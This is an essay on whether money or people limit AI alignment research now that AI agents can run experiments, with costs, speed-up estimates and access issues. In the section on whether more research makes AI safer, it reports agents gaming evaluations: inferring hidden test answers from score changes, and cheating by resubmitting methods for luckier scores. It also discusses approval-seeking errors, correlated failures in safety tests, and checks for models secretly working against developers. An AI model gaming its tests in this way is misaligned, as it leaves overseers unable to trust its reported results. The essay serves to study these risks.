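In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this at Anthropic on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.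 Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. But when they tried one of the AI agents' best methods on a commercial Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Agents as a third input

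In the earlier example, a field with $300 million a year employed all 1,000 willing researchers at $200,000 each and left $100 million unspent. Suppose each researcher finishes one project a year, and agents can take over four-fifths of the work on each project. The researcher still chooses the problem and checks the results, but can direct five projects a year, so their time costs $40,000 per project. If each project also takes 5,000 agent-hours at $20 an hour, the agents cost another $100,000. These numbers are illustrative, though the hourly price is close to what Wen and colleagues paid.

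projects a year = min(budget ÷ $140,000, 5 × people who can direct agents)

The field can now afford about 2,140 projects, which need only about 430 researchers. Funding is now the limit, because another $1 million would pay for seven more projects, while another willing researcher would have to wait for funding. The field could use up to $700 million a year, compared with $200 million before.

That result depends on the price of agents and on how many people can direct them:

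| Case, with $300 million a year | Projects the money can buy | Projects people can direct | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1,500 | 1,000 | People |
| Agents at $20 an hour | 2,140 | 5,000 | Money |
| Agents at $4 an hour | 5,000 | 5,000 | Both |
| Agents at $20 an hour, but only 200 people can direct them | 2,140 | 1,000 | People |

Agents make money scarcer when they are useful but expensive. If they cost less than $4 an hour, the field could pay for more projects than its researchers could direct, so people would again be the limit. In the last case, the other 800 researchers could still work without agents, but more computing power would add nothing. This case may be the most realistic, because the field is already short of senior people.

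### Agents do well when success has a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix in small, openly available models. These included deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score. They could not see the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

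For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human score.

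Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not improve them, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average.

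Having only one attempt put people at a particular disadvantage because a method scored zero unless it improved the model on every benchmark. An agent that scored zero could find the problem and fix it, but a person could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A fairer test would give experienced researchers the same 48 hours, chips and feedback as the agents.

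The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the cost of the chips used to train the models, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but they already had some direction from people, who had chosen the failures and built the benchmarks. The agents also began by reading earlier research, and on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, 98 per cent of their methods followed the same published approach. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents did much better when each started with a different research direction. It is therefore still unclear whether agents benefit from human direction, even on problems where results can be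 scored.

### Open questions are harder

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions without a score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. Agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate credits for chips. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

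The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the reviewers. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same basic design.

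Both agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. Another $1,000 would have added nothing, so judgement limited these two projects more than money did.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results and might have preferred their own approaches. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The engineering went better than expected, as nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may have better judgement too.

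A larger study, of 936 agents, found a similar pattern. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, the agents' papers scored higher than human preprints on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. Twenty per cent of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers.

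Agents therefore seem most useful for research that people have already turned into a measurable task. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes benchmark design as conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Agent foundations has the same difficulty. More computing power can't easily make up for a shortage of people in either area.

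### How much research do agents already lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

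Anthropic measured this itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and it sells the model it measured. The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much safety research Claude leads. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, that doesn't mean research goes a quarter faster.

How much faster it goes depends on the parts that people still do. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, then

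speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If agents do 40 per cent of a researcher's work eight times as fast, the researcher finishes projects only about 1.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise this to only about 1.7 times, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become the slowest step.

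Estimates of the actual speed-up at Anthropic differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence figure of about 1.55 times. Kwa (2026) calculated that each researcher's output had more than doubled, based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. On either estimate, people still do much of the work that determines the pace.

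The companies expect that to change. OpenAI says one of its systems can already do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a human-supervised automated researcher for both deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

### Access that money can't buy

A research group can have enough money and skilled staff but lack access to the models it needs to study. An outside group could repeat most of Chen and colleagues' work, because the code is public and the target models are small. But in one experiment, an agent corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's permission to run this experiment, however much funding they had.

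Companies began to offer some outsiders more access in 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what OpenAI agreed with four organisations:

- Apollo Research can study selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data and records of suspicious behaviour. It will assess whether the models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
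- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, mainly to help the company's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees.

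These arrangements help a few established organisations do work that the companies have agreed to, but not a doctoral student who wants to test a new idea on an unreleased model. That student needs the company's permission, and neither a larger grant nor another colleague would change that.

Access to computing power is easier to buy, but the price may rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd saw signs that it might already be rising. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems could make computing more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. In the example, a tenfold rise would increase the cost of a project with agents from $140,000 to $1.04 million, about five times the cost of a person doing it alone. Safety groups would then compete for chips with companies that can earn money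 from them.

### Would more research make AI safer?

Supporters of automated alignment research expect research labour to become abundant. Wen and colleagues say there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that thousands of agents could in principle do months of work in hours. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that agents could also test and improve methods for checking AI systems, which would help people automate further work safely.

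In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research done by AI agents could look convincing and still be dangerously wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers can't safely test a very capable AI system by giving it a chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. People are poor judges of how much that evidence shows. Agents trained to win people's approval will tend to make mistakes that people don't notice. Because the agents share training and data, many may make the same mistake.

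Shared mistakes matter a lot when developers combine several results. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five will miss it once in 3,125 cases (0.2⁵). But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that a common flaw makes all of them useless, all five will miss it about once in 20 cases, and running hundreds of similar tests would hardly reduce that risk.

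Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, and in other sciences, later experiments usually correct them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in alignment, developers might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

There is already some evidence that agents look for shortcuts. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. They caught these cases because they knew the rules and could inspect the code. The objection is therefore much stronger for a general judgement that a new system is safe than for research with a hidden test and clear rules.

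A separate worry is that the same agents will speed up AI development. Cotton-Barratt points out that automating alignment experiments takes nearly the same abilities as automating research that makes AI more capable. Mint reports that in one week of July, only about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety.

Suppose dangerous AI is six years away and safety researchers complete 500 useful projects a year, or 3,000 in all. If agents triple the speed of both capability and safety research, the danger arrives in two years and safety researchers still complete 3,000 projects. If agents triple the speed of capability research but only double that of safety research, safety researchers complete 2,000. Chen and colleagues consider a gap like this possible because results are easier to measure for capability than for alignment. Paul Christiano,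 who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects automated research to make AI improve much faster within a year or two. He also thinks that no available fix for models' cheating and lying is reliable yet (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Companies will probably automate their own research whatever safety researchers do, so refusing to use agents would only leave the safety field further behind. But this also weakens the case for spending charitable money on better research agents in general. Cotton-Barratt concludes that speeding up the automation of experiments is not a priority, and that people should work on what the agents ought to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes building more benchmarks for safety research, so that AI systems improve at it as quickly as at other research. Both proposals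 need people who understand which failures matter and can tell when a good score is misleading.

### Signs that money has become the tighter limit

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, and how researchers spend their time. A rising share for computing would fit a field that can turn money into research, but it could also mean that chips had become more expensive. It would be more convincing to find that:

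- groups with people who can direct agents regularly run out of computing budget while they still have good questions to test
- researchers spend more time waiting for computing power and less time checking a backlog of results
- the extra results hold up under expert review about as often as earlier ones did.

A funder could test this by choosing similar research groups and randomly giving half $200,000 each for computing. Each of the others would get an experienced researcher for a year, with the salary paid from elsewhere. Experts would then judge the work without knowing what each group had received. If the computing money produced at least as much good research as the extra person, those groups would no longer have a talent gap by the definition 80,000 Hours gave in 2015. The funder should run the test separately for measurable problems and open questions, since computing power could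 easily be more useful than an extra researcher for measurable problems but less useful for open questions.
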